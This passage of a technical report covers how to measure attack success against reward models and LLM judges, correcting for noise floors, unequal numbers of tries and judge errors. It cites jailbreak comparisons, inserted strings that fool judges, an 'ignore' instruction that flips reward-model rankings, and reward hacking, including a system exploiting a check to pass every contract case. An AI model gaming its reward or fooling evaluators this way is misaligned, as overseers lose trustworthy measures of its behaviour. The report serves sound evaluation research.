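With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 50$, this gives 64%. A reward model's noise floor can therefore be negligible per response but large per prompt.

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same $p$. If a tenth of the prompts have a 20% chance per try and the rest have none, the average chance is still 2%, but fifty tries succeed on only 10% of prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the same effect in language models that attempt a problem repeatedly, where the growth of the average success rate depends on how single-attempt success rates are distributed among problems. Putting the average chance into the formula gives an upper limit on the noise floor, and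 the actual floor has to be measured from $k$ control responses per prompt.

Tamber and colleagues report a 2.33% success rate for sentence insertions, counting each insertion separately and making at least 100 per text. If a text counted as a success when any of 100 insertions worked, the rate could be as high as 91% for the same reward model and sentences.

Comparisons between attacks also need equal numbers of tries. Li, Wu and Liu found that the median string made an LLM judge accept 30.3% of the wrong answers it had rejected. When a success by any string in the pool counted, the rate exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. On one dataset, their 936 strings fooled Llama 3.3 70B on 99.85% of prompts, compared with 67.99% for a list of ten strings from earlier research. The new strings may well be better, but they also had more than ninety times as many tries.

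### Resampled prompts against published jailbreaks

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier comparison of 17 methods for jailbreaking, or getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. The earlier comparison counted a method as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 tries worked, but gave the unmodified prompts only one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%.

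Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 unmodified prompts at a high temperature. For 83% of prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Most of the other published methods scored below 60% on this model. The 83% and the best jailbreak's 88% come from different judges, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the jailbreak is better than resampling. But a score below 60% with 50 tries is not evidence that an attack adds anything.

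In a test of 49 sampling configurations of one language model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in most configurations, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but gave more prompts a small chance instead of almost none. Control responses sampled at a different temperature from the attack's could therefore give the wrong floor even if the control and attack responses have the same success rate per try.

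Most of this carries over to reward models. An attack with $k$ tries should have to beat ordinary responses with $k$ tries, and the evaluator should measure the effect of repetition instead of calculating it from an average. But a success can mean something different. If an unmodified prompt produces a harmful answer on the fortieth try, the language model has complied, so resampling is a rival attack. When an ordinary response meets the success condition for a reward model, the cause may be a wrong gold label rather than a failure of the reward model.

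The any-of-$k$ count also fits reward models less well than it fits jailbreaks. A jailbreaker may want only one harmful answer. To learn whether any of $k$ responses fooled a reward model, someone has to judge the quality of all of them, and the algorithms that use reward models don't do that.

### When the proxy reward picks one response

Selecting one response by its proxy reward and passing only that one to the gold judge can raise or lower the floor. Picking the highest score makes the proxy condition easier to meet, because the best of four ordinary responses scores above the average 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single response. The selected response also tends to be better, which makes the gold condition harder to meet. The net effect depends on the correlation between proxy and gold rewards.

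The table uses the normal model from the previous section. Each entry is the share of prompts on which the kept ordinary response has an above-average proxy reward and a below-average gold reward.

| Correlation | One response | Best of 4 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21.8% | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 25.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 16.6% | 2.1% |

With four candidates, the noise floor rises in every row. With fifty, it rises in the first row and falls in the others. At a correlation of 0.5, counting a success when any of the four candidates qualifies would give a rate of 52%, about twice the rate from checking only the candidate with the highest proxy reward.

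Real scores can behave differently, because picking the best of many responses depends on the very highest proxy scores, where the normal model is least reliable. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores against a normal distribution and found departures, particularly in the tails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes best-of-$n$ as particularly vulnerable to errors among the highest-scoring responses, which its experiments simulate by reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for those responses only. Wahi calculated an exact example in which the average true reward is 0.31 for one response, rises to 0.68 as the number of candidates grows and then falls towards 0.10. With a different proxy for the same true reward, the average falls from the start.

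High proxy scores among the picks don't show which case applies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to pick from up to 405 ordinary responses per prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model's picks had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares the proxy ranks of responses in a fixed pool with their true utility.

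An evaluator can measure the effect for every number of candidates with one pool of ordinary responses. Score a pool of $m$ responses to a prompt and rank them by proxy reward, with the highest first. The response at rank $j$ is the best of a random subset of $k$ with probability

$$\binom{m-j}{k-1}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If four candidates are drawn at random from eight responses, the top-ranked response would be picked half the time, the second 29%, the third 14%, the fourth 6% and the fifth 1%. The gold judge labels these five, and the floor for that prompt is the total probability of those that meet the success condition. Aouad and colleagues average over subsets in this way, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

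### Unequal tries in the Adv-RM comparison

The comparison of attacks by Bukharin and colleagues shows the problem with unmatched selection. For their own attack, Adv-RM, they used four candidates per prompt and filtered them by the disagreement between two reward models. For synonym swapping and style rewriting, the main text describes 50 candidates per prompt, filtered by the difference in reward. The appendix instead gives 100 candidates for synonym swapping, from which they kept those with the largest rise in proxy reward, and lists only five styles for rewriting. It mentions no selection for the overtrained policy.

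The other attacks had many more tries, but Adv-RM had the better selection method. Its disagreement score gives the second reward model 8 to 12 times the weight of the target, so Adv-RM usually keeps a response that the second model scores very low, which favours bad responses. Choosing synonym swaps by how much they raise the proxy reward doesn't favour bad text, and may even favour swaps that improve it. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of candidates and the same selection score.

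The experiment lacks a control in which ordinary responses from the language model, four per prompt, go through the same disagreement filter and the same two success conditions. This control would have taken little extra work, because Bukharin and colleagues had already sampled ordinary responses to compute their z-scores, and their gold judge in this experiment was a reward model. In the tests with human annotators, it would have added 50 pairs per reward model to those the annotators were already judging blind.

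This control could not overturn the main result. However the filter works, the kept response can succeed only if at least one of the four candidates would, so the floor is at most four times the rate for a single response. Under the strict rule, the normal model gives a single-response rate of 0.23% at a correlation of 0.5, so the floor is at most about 0.9%. Adv-RM's strict success rates were above 90%.

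The control matters much more for the weaker attacks. The table's best-of-50 column ranges from 2.1% to 32.4% depending on the correlation, so synonym swapping's 18.8% under the standard rule could be well above or well below the rate for ordinary responses. The table is only a rough guide to edits of a single text. The closest control would try the same number of random synonym swaps, keep the one with the highest proxy reward and compare it with the original text.

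## Subtracting the noise floor

The simplest correction is to subtract the noise floor $p_0$, the success rate of control responses, from the raw success rate $p_1$ of attacked responses, using the same counting rule for both. If attacked responses meet the rule on 40% of prompts and control responses on 25%, the excess is 15 percentage points. This correction makes no assumption about why control responses succeed and requires only that the attack be the one systematic difference between the two groups.

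The plain difference has a ceiling, because an attack can't add a success on a prompt where the control response already succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds on every prompt against two reward models, with noise floors of 25% and 8%. The excess is 75 points for the first and 92 for the second, so the second model looks weaker, even though the attack succeeded equally often against both.

### Abbott's formula

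Researchers who test insecticides have the same problem, because some insects in a trial die without any poison. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, gave the correction that now bears his name. It assumes that a success can come about in two independent ways: through the background, with probability $p_0$, or through the attack's own effect, with probability $q$. An attempt then fails only if both fail to produce a success:

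$$1 - p_1 = (1-p_0)(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

An attack that always succeeds now gets 100% regardless of the noise floor. In the made-up example below, both corrections reverse the ranking from the raw rates.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 40% | 32% |
| Noise floor | 25% | 8% |
| Plain difference | 15 points | 24 points |
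| Abbott rate | 20% | 26% |

The two corrections can also disagree with each other. A reward model with a raw rate of 60% and a floor of 40% has a difference of 20 points, smaller than B's, and an Abbott rate of 33%, larger than B's. The difference measures how many more bad responses the attack gets past the reward model. The Abbott rate is better for comparing how easily an attack breaks models with different floors.

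Independence is plausible for insects that die of old age during a trial, but less so for reward models, because the prompts with the noisiest scores may also be the easiest to attack. Suppose that on half of the prompts control responses succeed 40% of the time and the attack's own effect works 50% of the time, and that both rates are zero on the other half. The raw rate is 35% and the floor is 20%, so the Abbott rate is 19%, although the attack's own effect averages 25%. Applying the formula to each half separately gives the right answer, so an evaluator who suspects such a pattern should compute the rate within groups of similar prompts, such as coding and mathematics.

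The Abbott rate also needs its own margin of error, because reusing the raw rate's variance makes it look more reliable than it is (Rosenheim and Hoy, 1989, *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*). Both corrected rates can be negative when control responses succeed more often than attacked ones. An evaluator should report negative values as they are, since rounding them up to zero inflates the average over several attacks.

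### How high a floor is too high

*Insecticide resistance and behavioural adaptation as a response to long-lasting insecticidal net*, a study of malaria mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, describes the World Health Organization's rule for testing insecticides on mosquitoes. If fewer than 5% of the control insects die, the researchers leave the result uncorrected. If between 5% and 20% die, they apply Abbott's formula, and if more than 20% die, they discard the test.

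By that standard, many counts of successful attacks would need correction. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the sign-only rule's floor would be high enough to require Abbott's formula if each prompt has one response, and to require discarding the test if the attacker keeps the best of four. The strict rule's floor would be low enough to need no correction.

The cutoffs are conventions for mosquito tests, and a high floor in a reward model study doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ran the experiment badly. But it does make the result depend heavily on the correction's assumptions. Tightening the counting rule is often a better remedy. A stricter rule can't raise the raw success rate, but it can raise the excess over the floor if the floor falls by more than the raw rate does. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and an attack succeeds 30% of the time under the sign-only rule and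 28% of the time when the gold loss must exceed one standard deviation. The floors are 16.7% and 3.1%, so the excess rises from 13 to 25 points.

### On how many prompts did the attack make the difference?

An attack can change the outcome on more than 15% of prompts and still produce an excess of 15 points, because it can also undo chance successes. For example, it might rewrite a poor response and remove the phrase that the reward model overrated. The table shows one way reward model A's 40% and 25% could arise from 100 prompts.

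| | Control response fails | Control response succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked response succeeds | 22 | 18 |
| Attacked response fails | 53 | 7 |

The attack produced a success on 22 prompts and undid one on 7, and the difference between them is the excess of 15. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work that they first published in 2000, derived the limits that the two rates place on the share of cases in which a cause made the difference:

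$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

The lower limit holds because successes that the attack undoes can only shrink the excess. The upper limit holds because every prompt that the attack turns from a failure into a success is both an attack success and a control failure. The share lies between 15% and 40% for reward model A and between 24% and 32% for B. These ranges overlap, so the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which model had more outcomes changed by the attack. Narrowing the limits requires more data or assumptions. Li and Pearl proved the bounds in 2019, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

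If we assume monotonicity, which here means that the attack never undoes a success, the share equals the plain difference. The Abbott rate is then also the chance that the attack succeeds on a prompt where the control response fails, even without independence. In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, that chance is 19%, although 19% is the wrong estimate of the attack's own effect.

Readers of a published rate may instead want to know what share of the successes happened because of the attack. Tian and Pearl show that this share is at least $1 - p_0/p_1$, with or without monotonicity. If the raw rate is more than twice the floor, the attack was necessary for most of the successes. They mention that courts have often used the same doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. B's raw rate is four times its floor, so the attack accounts for at least 75% of the successes.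 A's is only 1.6 times its floor, so the guaranteed share is 37.5%. The published rates of *AdvJudge-Zero* are 80.9% with the inserted strings and 37.7% without. The first is just over twice the second, so the guaranteed share is 53%.

In medicine, nobody can treat and not treat the same patient, so researchers never see the four cells of the table. An evaluator often can, by scoring both an edited text and its original. If the labels are reliable, counting the cases in each cell gives the exact share, so the limits are unnecessary.

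The cells are harder to interpret when the control response is a fresh sample. Suppose an attack does nothing, and attacked and control responses each succeed by chance on 25% of prompts. The attacked response succeeds where the control fails on 19% of prompts, and the reverse happens on another 19%. Reporting only the first figure would give a useless attack a 19% success rate, while the difference between the two overall success rates is zero.

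### Counting only pairs that started in the right order

Some studies avoid subtraction by attacking only the pairs that the reward model ordered correctly beforehand. In the table of 100 prompts, this excludes the 25 on which the control response succeeds. The attack succeeds on 22 of the other 75, a rate of 29%. The Abbott rate is 20% because it subtracts from those 22 the 7 prompts on which the control succeeds and the attack fails.

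Tamber and colleagues had good reason to exclude misordered pairs. Their 3-billion-parameter reward model without adversarial training was 65.3% accurate on RewardBench 2 and 61.3% accurate on PPE's human preferences. Without a filter, a large share of the "successful attacks" would have been errors the model made on the unedited text. Their filter removed a prompt if any of the evaluated models scored a rejected response above the chosen one, and every model was tested on the same prompts.

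Using the same prompts for every model makes the results comparable, because a separate filter for each model would test a weak model only on its easiest pairs. Suppose one reward model orders 60% of pairs correctly and another 90%, and an attack flips 30% of each model's correct pairs. The attack's conditional success rate is 30% on both. If the attack fixes none of the existing errors, the first model is wrong on 58% of all pairs after the attack and the second on 37%.

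A shared filter also has a drawback, because it keeps only the prompts that every model ranked correctly. The lowest RewardBench 2 accuracy among the 3-billion-parameter models was 64.3%. If that figure counts a prompt as correct only when the chosen response beats all three others, the filter removed more than a third of the benchmark. The remaining pairs probably have larger score gaps, which makes them harder to flip. Adding another reward model could also change which prompts remain, and therefore every other model's success rate.

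The filter matters more when attacks succeed less often, so the low success rates of well-defended models can look more reassuring than they should. The model that Tamber and colleagues trained most heavily against random edits had a conditional success rate of 29.7% for such edits and a RewardBench 2 accuracy of 65.7%. On the same reading of accuracy, at least one of the three rejected responses beat the chosen one on 34.3% of prompts, so between 11% and 34% of all rejected responses outscored their chosen response. If the edits worked equally often on the other pairs and repaired no errors, 38% to 54% of edited rejected responses would outscore the chosen one. For the model without adversarial training, the same calculation only raises the rate from 93.3% to between 94% and 96%.

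### Accuracy drops under rewording

Studies of robustness often report how much a reward model's accuracy falls when the text changes. This is a plain difference with the floor already subtracted, because the share of wrongly ordered pairs before the change plays the part of the floor:

$$\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after} = \text{error after} - \text{error before}.$$

Wu and colleagues use this measure in *reWordBench*, where they apply 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. They compute each drop only on the pairs the transformation applies to. The table compares a reward model trained the standard way with one trained to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The last column is the drop divided by the original accuracy, which is the Abbott rate. In two rows, the published drop differs by 0.1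 from the difference between the rounded accuracies.

| Category and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Abbott rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 16% |
| Chat, paraphrase-trained | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 9% |
| Hard chat, standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 24% |
| Hard chat, paraphrase-trained | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Safety, standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11% |
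| Safety, paraphrase-trained | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 7% |
| Reasoning, standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 24% |
| Reasoning, paraphrase-trained | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 19% |

The standard model's drops on chat and hard chat look almost the same, but the model had fewer correct orderings to lose on hard chat, so it lost a larger share of them.

In the safety rows, paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the standard model ordered more pairs correctly both before and after the transformations. The drop alone is therefore not enough to compare the models. Wu and colleagues warn that a perfectly robust reward model of low quality would be useless, and they report accuracy on the transformed pairs alongside the drop.

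The bounds of Tian and Pearl apply here too. One transformation places the chosen response before the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it. It reduced the accuracy of a reward model with standard training from 85.5% to 28.2%, far worse than guessing. Given this net drop of 57.3 points, the transformation turned a correct ordering into a wrong one on between 57% and 72% of pairs. Where the drops in the table are smaller, repaired errors could offset a larger share of the newly wrong orderings. On chat, the standard model's accuracy dropped by 15.3 points, but up to 21.7% of the pairs could be newly wrong.

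An accuracy drop under rewording is related to an attack success rate but doesn't measure the same thing. Most of the transformations change both responses, so they don't necessarily favour the bad one, and none of them involves a search against the reward model. Wu and colleagues expect that targeted attacks would cause larger drops. They also found that some transformations changed the scores drastically while accuracy barely fell. Counts change only when an ordering reverses, so the scores are worth checking as well.

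### The gap between average rewards

Wahi describes a continuous version of the subtraction. The proxy gap of a policy is its average proxy reward minus its average true reward, $g(\pi) = J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$. Subtracting the gap of the base policy $\pi_0$ separates the error that existed before optimisation from the error that optimisation added:

$$g(\pi) - g(\pi_0) = \big[J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)\big] - \big[J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)\big].$$

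Wahi's exact example has five possible outputs with known probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1. One proxy overrates rare outputs, and another overrates the most common one. The table shows the results of optimising each proxy with a restricted optimiser, which stands in for prompt optimisation. The values before optimisation follow from the published probabilities.

| | Proxy that overrates rare outputs | Proxy that overrates the commonest output |
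|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward, before and after | 0.30, 0.79 | 0.75, 0.87 |
| Average true reward, before and after | 0.31, 0.60 | 0.31, 0.04 |
| Gap before | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gap after | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Change in gap | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The gap grew under both proxies, but under the first the true reward nearly doubled. That proxy exaggerated a real improvement, which isn't hacking by any of the definitions in this report's first section. So a positive change in the gap can't replace the two averages, which Wahi requires separately.

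Wahi also warns that the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset, so it only makes sense when both rewards share a declared scale. Subtracting the base policy's gap cancels a constant offset, because the same constant appears in both terms, but it doesn't cancel a change of units. Doubling every score from the first proxy would raise the change in the gap from 0.20 to 0.69 without changing any responses. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on ordinary responses before subtracting avoids this problem.

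### What subtraction can hide

Subtracting the noise floor discounts successes by ordinary responses, even when they come from real exploits. Wahi notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning. In Wahi's second case, more than half of the final gap existed before optimisation began, because the base policy already produced the overrated output half of the time. Similarly, if a language model usually writes long answers and the reward model overrates length, there would be many control successes, and subtracting them would make the reward model look safer.

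These exploits deserve particular attention because training can immediately reinforce a habit the language model already has, whereas it must first discover a rare one. The noise floor should therefore not be treated as harmless. In the earlier example with noisy labels, about a third of the floor came from real reward model errors. Reading the control successes, or relabelling them more carefully, shows how much of a measured floor comes from such errors.

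Subtraction can also understate an exploit's reach when the system uses it on cases it would have passed anyway. Wahi cites 47 contract-analysis cases on which the pass rate was 100% with an exploit and 68.1% without it, a difference of 15 cases. If the system used the exploit on every case, none of the 47 passes is evidence that it can do the task. The 68.1% may consist largely of honest passes, so it is a performance baseline rather than a noise floor, but subtracting it is misleading in the same way.

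When the noise floor is close to the raw success rate, the excess doesn't show whether the attack is weak or the reward model is bad. Raw rates of 5% and 52% with floors of 3% and 50% both leave an excess of 2 points. In the first case, the reward model seldom rewards bad responses and the attack hardly changes that. In the second, it makes so many mistakes on ordinary responses that an attacker barely needs to do anything. A reward model that assigns scores at random would put half of the rejected responses above the chosen ones, before and after any single rewriting, so its excess would be zero and it would look perfectly robust. A stronger attack that is known to work on other reward models can help tell the cases apart, as can the reward model's ordinary accuracy.

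Evaluators should therefore publish the raw rate, the floor and the excess together, for example "40% raw, 25% floor, 15 points excess, 128 prompts". From the first two numbers, a reader can calculate the Abbott rate, the limits on the share of prompts where the attack made the difference, and the minimum share of successes that depended on the attack. The excess alone is not enough for these calculations, because a raw rate of 16% over a floor of 1% also gives 15 points.

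## Checking the gold judge on attacked responses

The noise floor includes the gold judge's mistakes on ordinary responses, but attacked text can cause mistakes that ordinary text doesn't. If gibberish in the middle of a long answer fools the judge as well as the reward model, the evaluator doesn't count a real success (a missed success). If the judge marks down a good response because a swapped synonym looks odd, the evaluator counts a success that never happened (a false success). Control responses contain neither the gibberish nor the synonym, so they can't be used to measure either mistake.

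### From judge errors to a measured rate

The gold judge's verdict matters only for attempts that already meet the proxy condition, so the formulas in this section apply to those attempts. Let $a$ be the share of them that are true successes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other attempts that it counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate for jailbreaks, and the same formula holds here:

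$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this because it only means the judge makes the same total number of errors on each system, and the measured rate depends on how far false successes outnumber missed ones.

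The same problem affects the comparison of attacked and control responses. If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both, the false successes would largely cancel, and the measured excess would be the true excess multiplied by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. If these rates differ between the two, the measured excess can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured such differences in a study of how often language models invent facts about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic scorer labelled the answers to several follow-up prompts. It had a high F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) of 0.916 over all prompts, but its FPR ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, that spread could be due to chance. A larger test on matched cases gave clearer evidence.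 By the scorer's labels, one prompt raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points, compared with 2.3 points by a separate rater's labels. The 95% interval for the scorer's overstatement ran from 1.3 to 12.8 points. The separate rater was also a language model, so the true difference remains uncertain.

Judge errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

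### Solving for the true rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate. With $m$ for the measured rate,

$$a = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, proposed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the two systems above, it gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$, both equal to 0.5. When the TPR is 100%, it has the same form as Abbott's formula, with the FPR as the floor.

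The weak point is the denominator. A judge that counts true successes and other attempts equally often has a TPR equal to its FPR, so its measured rate is the same whatever the true rate, and the estimator divides by zero. A judge slightly better than that gives an answer, but dividing by a small number magnifies every sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. For $n$ judged attempts, with error rates estimated from $n_1$ hand-labelled true successes and $n_0$ hand-labelled other attempts, it is

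$$\text{Var}(a) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

Suppose the true success rate is 50%, the judge scores 128 attempts, and the evaluator has 50 hand-labeled successes and 50 hand-labeled failures. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 7 points. It grows to 16 points with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, it reaches 33 points, and a 95% interval covers every possible rate.

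*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor customer-service agents, points out that a judge's measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. Even with such labels, the limit may be loose. If the judge counts none of 128 attempts as successful and its TPR is 20%, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

### Three judges on the same attacks

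The best evidence that this matters for reward models comes from human and LLM judgments collected by Bukharin and colleagues. The table shows success rates under the pairwise rule, with each human rate based on about 50 pairs and each LLM rate on 128 prompts.

| Reward model and attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, synonym swapping | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B, overtrained policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
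| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, synonym swapping | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overtrained policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B, synonym swapping | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Nemotron 340B, overtrained policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

All three judges rank Adv-RM first against every reward model, so the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the judge, but the ranking of the weaker attacks does. Against Llama-Nemotron, synonym swapping is about four times as successful as the overtrained policy when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, but only about half as successful when the humans are.

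If the human rate is the true rate, the formula sets limits on the LLM judges' errors. On synonym swapping against Skywork, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of attempts as successes when only 20% were, so it must have wrongly counted at least 45% of the unsuccessful attempts. On Adv-RM against Llama-Nemotron, the Llama judge counted 24% of attempts as successes, which means it caught at most 29% of the true successes. On Adv-RM against Skywork, it caught 99%. These limits ignore sampling error and the annotators' own mistakes, but the gap between 29% and 99% is too large for either to explain.

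Llama may have missed so many successes because it judged the rest of a long answer favourably and overlooked the gibberish in the middle. The reward model and the judge may also share a weakness, since both derive from Meta's Llama models. Bukharin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Subtracting a noise floor would not have corrected this. With Llama as the judge, the success rates against the same reward model were 1% for synonym swapping and 3% for the overtrained policy, so the floor for ordinary responses was probably low too. Adv-RM's excess over that floor would have been a little over 20 points, compared with a success rate of 83% under human judgment.

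### Correcting by precision alone

A simpler correction from jailbreak research multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) used it in an audit of judges. The audit covered four language models and included 6,642 human labels of their responses to harmful requests, which were sent unaltered or through four attack methods. For one of the models, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after the correction. That attack samples up to 10,000 responses to randomly altered prompts, so even a judge with a low FPR will probably make at least one false positive.

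The audit also tested four other judges on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the four judges would probably be more accurate on all responses. Crayton shows how much such selection can matter. The scorer's precision for one prompt was 67% in a sample rich in difficult cases and 96% in a representative one.

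The preprint gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the preprint also describes the number of responses as falling from the most harmless score to the most harmful. Correcting a measured success rate of 50% for precision gives 11% if precision is 22%, and 39% if it is 78%. Neither precision would apply to every attack, because precision depends on the true success rate. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of 90% when half of the attempts succeed and 32% when one in twenty does.

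The precision correction also ignores missed successes. The measured rate times the precision is the share of attempts that are true successes and that the judge counted, so

$$m \times \text{precision} = \text{TPR}\cdot a.$$

The result equals the true rate only if the judge never passes a harmful response as safe. Schwinn and colleagues could not check this because they had no labels for the responses the judge had passed.

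*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026; not the Gao of the 2022 scaling study) has labels for both kinds. It covers 596 responses to harmful requests, each labelled by majority vote of three people. A classifier trained to recognise harmful responses counted too many successes, while three general language models used as judges counted too few. The published precision and recall imply that people labelled 270 responses (45%) as harmful, and the table's other rates follow from the same figures.

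| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | Measured rate times precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The same responses give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The precision correction brings the classifier's estimate within about a point of the true rate but moves Phi-3.5-mini's further away. It barely changes the estimates from the two Qwen models, because their few positive verdicts are mostly right. Gao warns that the correction doesn't fix low recall (TPR). The three language models are small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so stronger judges may miss far fewer successes. But the much larger Llama 3 405B missed most of the Adv-RM successes against Llama-Nemotron.

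### Labelling a sample by hand

An evaluator can find both kinds of error by labelling some attempts that the judge counted as successes and some that it didn't. The evaluator has to sample the attacked and control responses separately. Attempts that fail the proxy condition need no labels, because they can't be successes whatever the gold verdict is.

Annotators should apply the counting rule's criterion, such as whether the response is worse than its reference, without knowing the judge's verdict or which responses are attacked. Schwinn and colleagues required hired annotators to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples, then reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of them. Such a check is even more useful for subtle quality differences, where people disagree more often.

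In this invented example, the judge scores 200 attacked and 200 control responses that all meet the proxy condition. The annotators label 40 counted and 40 uncounted attempts from each group.

| | Attacked | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Counted by the judge | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| True successes among 40 counted | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |
| True successes among 40 uncounted | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) |
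| Corrected rate | 48% | 19% |
| Judge's TPR | 63% | 80% |
| Judge's FPR | 19% | 12% |

The corrected rate for the attacked responses is $0.40 \times 0.75 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.48$. The first product is the share of attempts that are successes the judge counted, and the second is the share that are successes it missed. The excess over the control responses grows from 15 points to 29 because the judge misses many more successes in the attacked group. Correcting by precision alone would give 30% for the attacked responses and 15% for the controls, leaving the excess at 15 points.

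The same products give the error rates for attacked responses, a TPR of $0.30/0.48$ and an FPR of $0.10/0.52$. Reading these rates directly off the 80 labels, as 30 of 42 and 10 of 38, would be wrong because the sample contains equal numbers of counted and uncounted attempts and the full set doesn't. With the rates from the raw labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would return 30% instead of 48%.

With the properly weighted error rates, the estimator returns exactly 48%, so it adds nothing for the group that supplied the labels. It is useful when the evaluator runs the same attack on new prompts and reuses the labels. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator stays valid when the true success rate changes, provided the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, whereas a correction based on precision fails.

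Reusing error rates across different kinds of text is much riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used an LLM judge to compare two language models on biology questions. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With one set of error rates for both models, it was estimated to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 9 points on the first model's answers and by 38 on the second's. Attacked and control responses can differ at least as much as the answers of two language models, so they need separate error rates. The attacked responses also need new rates for each attack and reward model.

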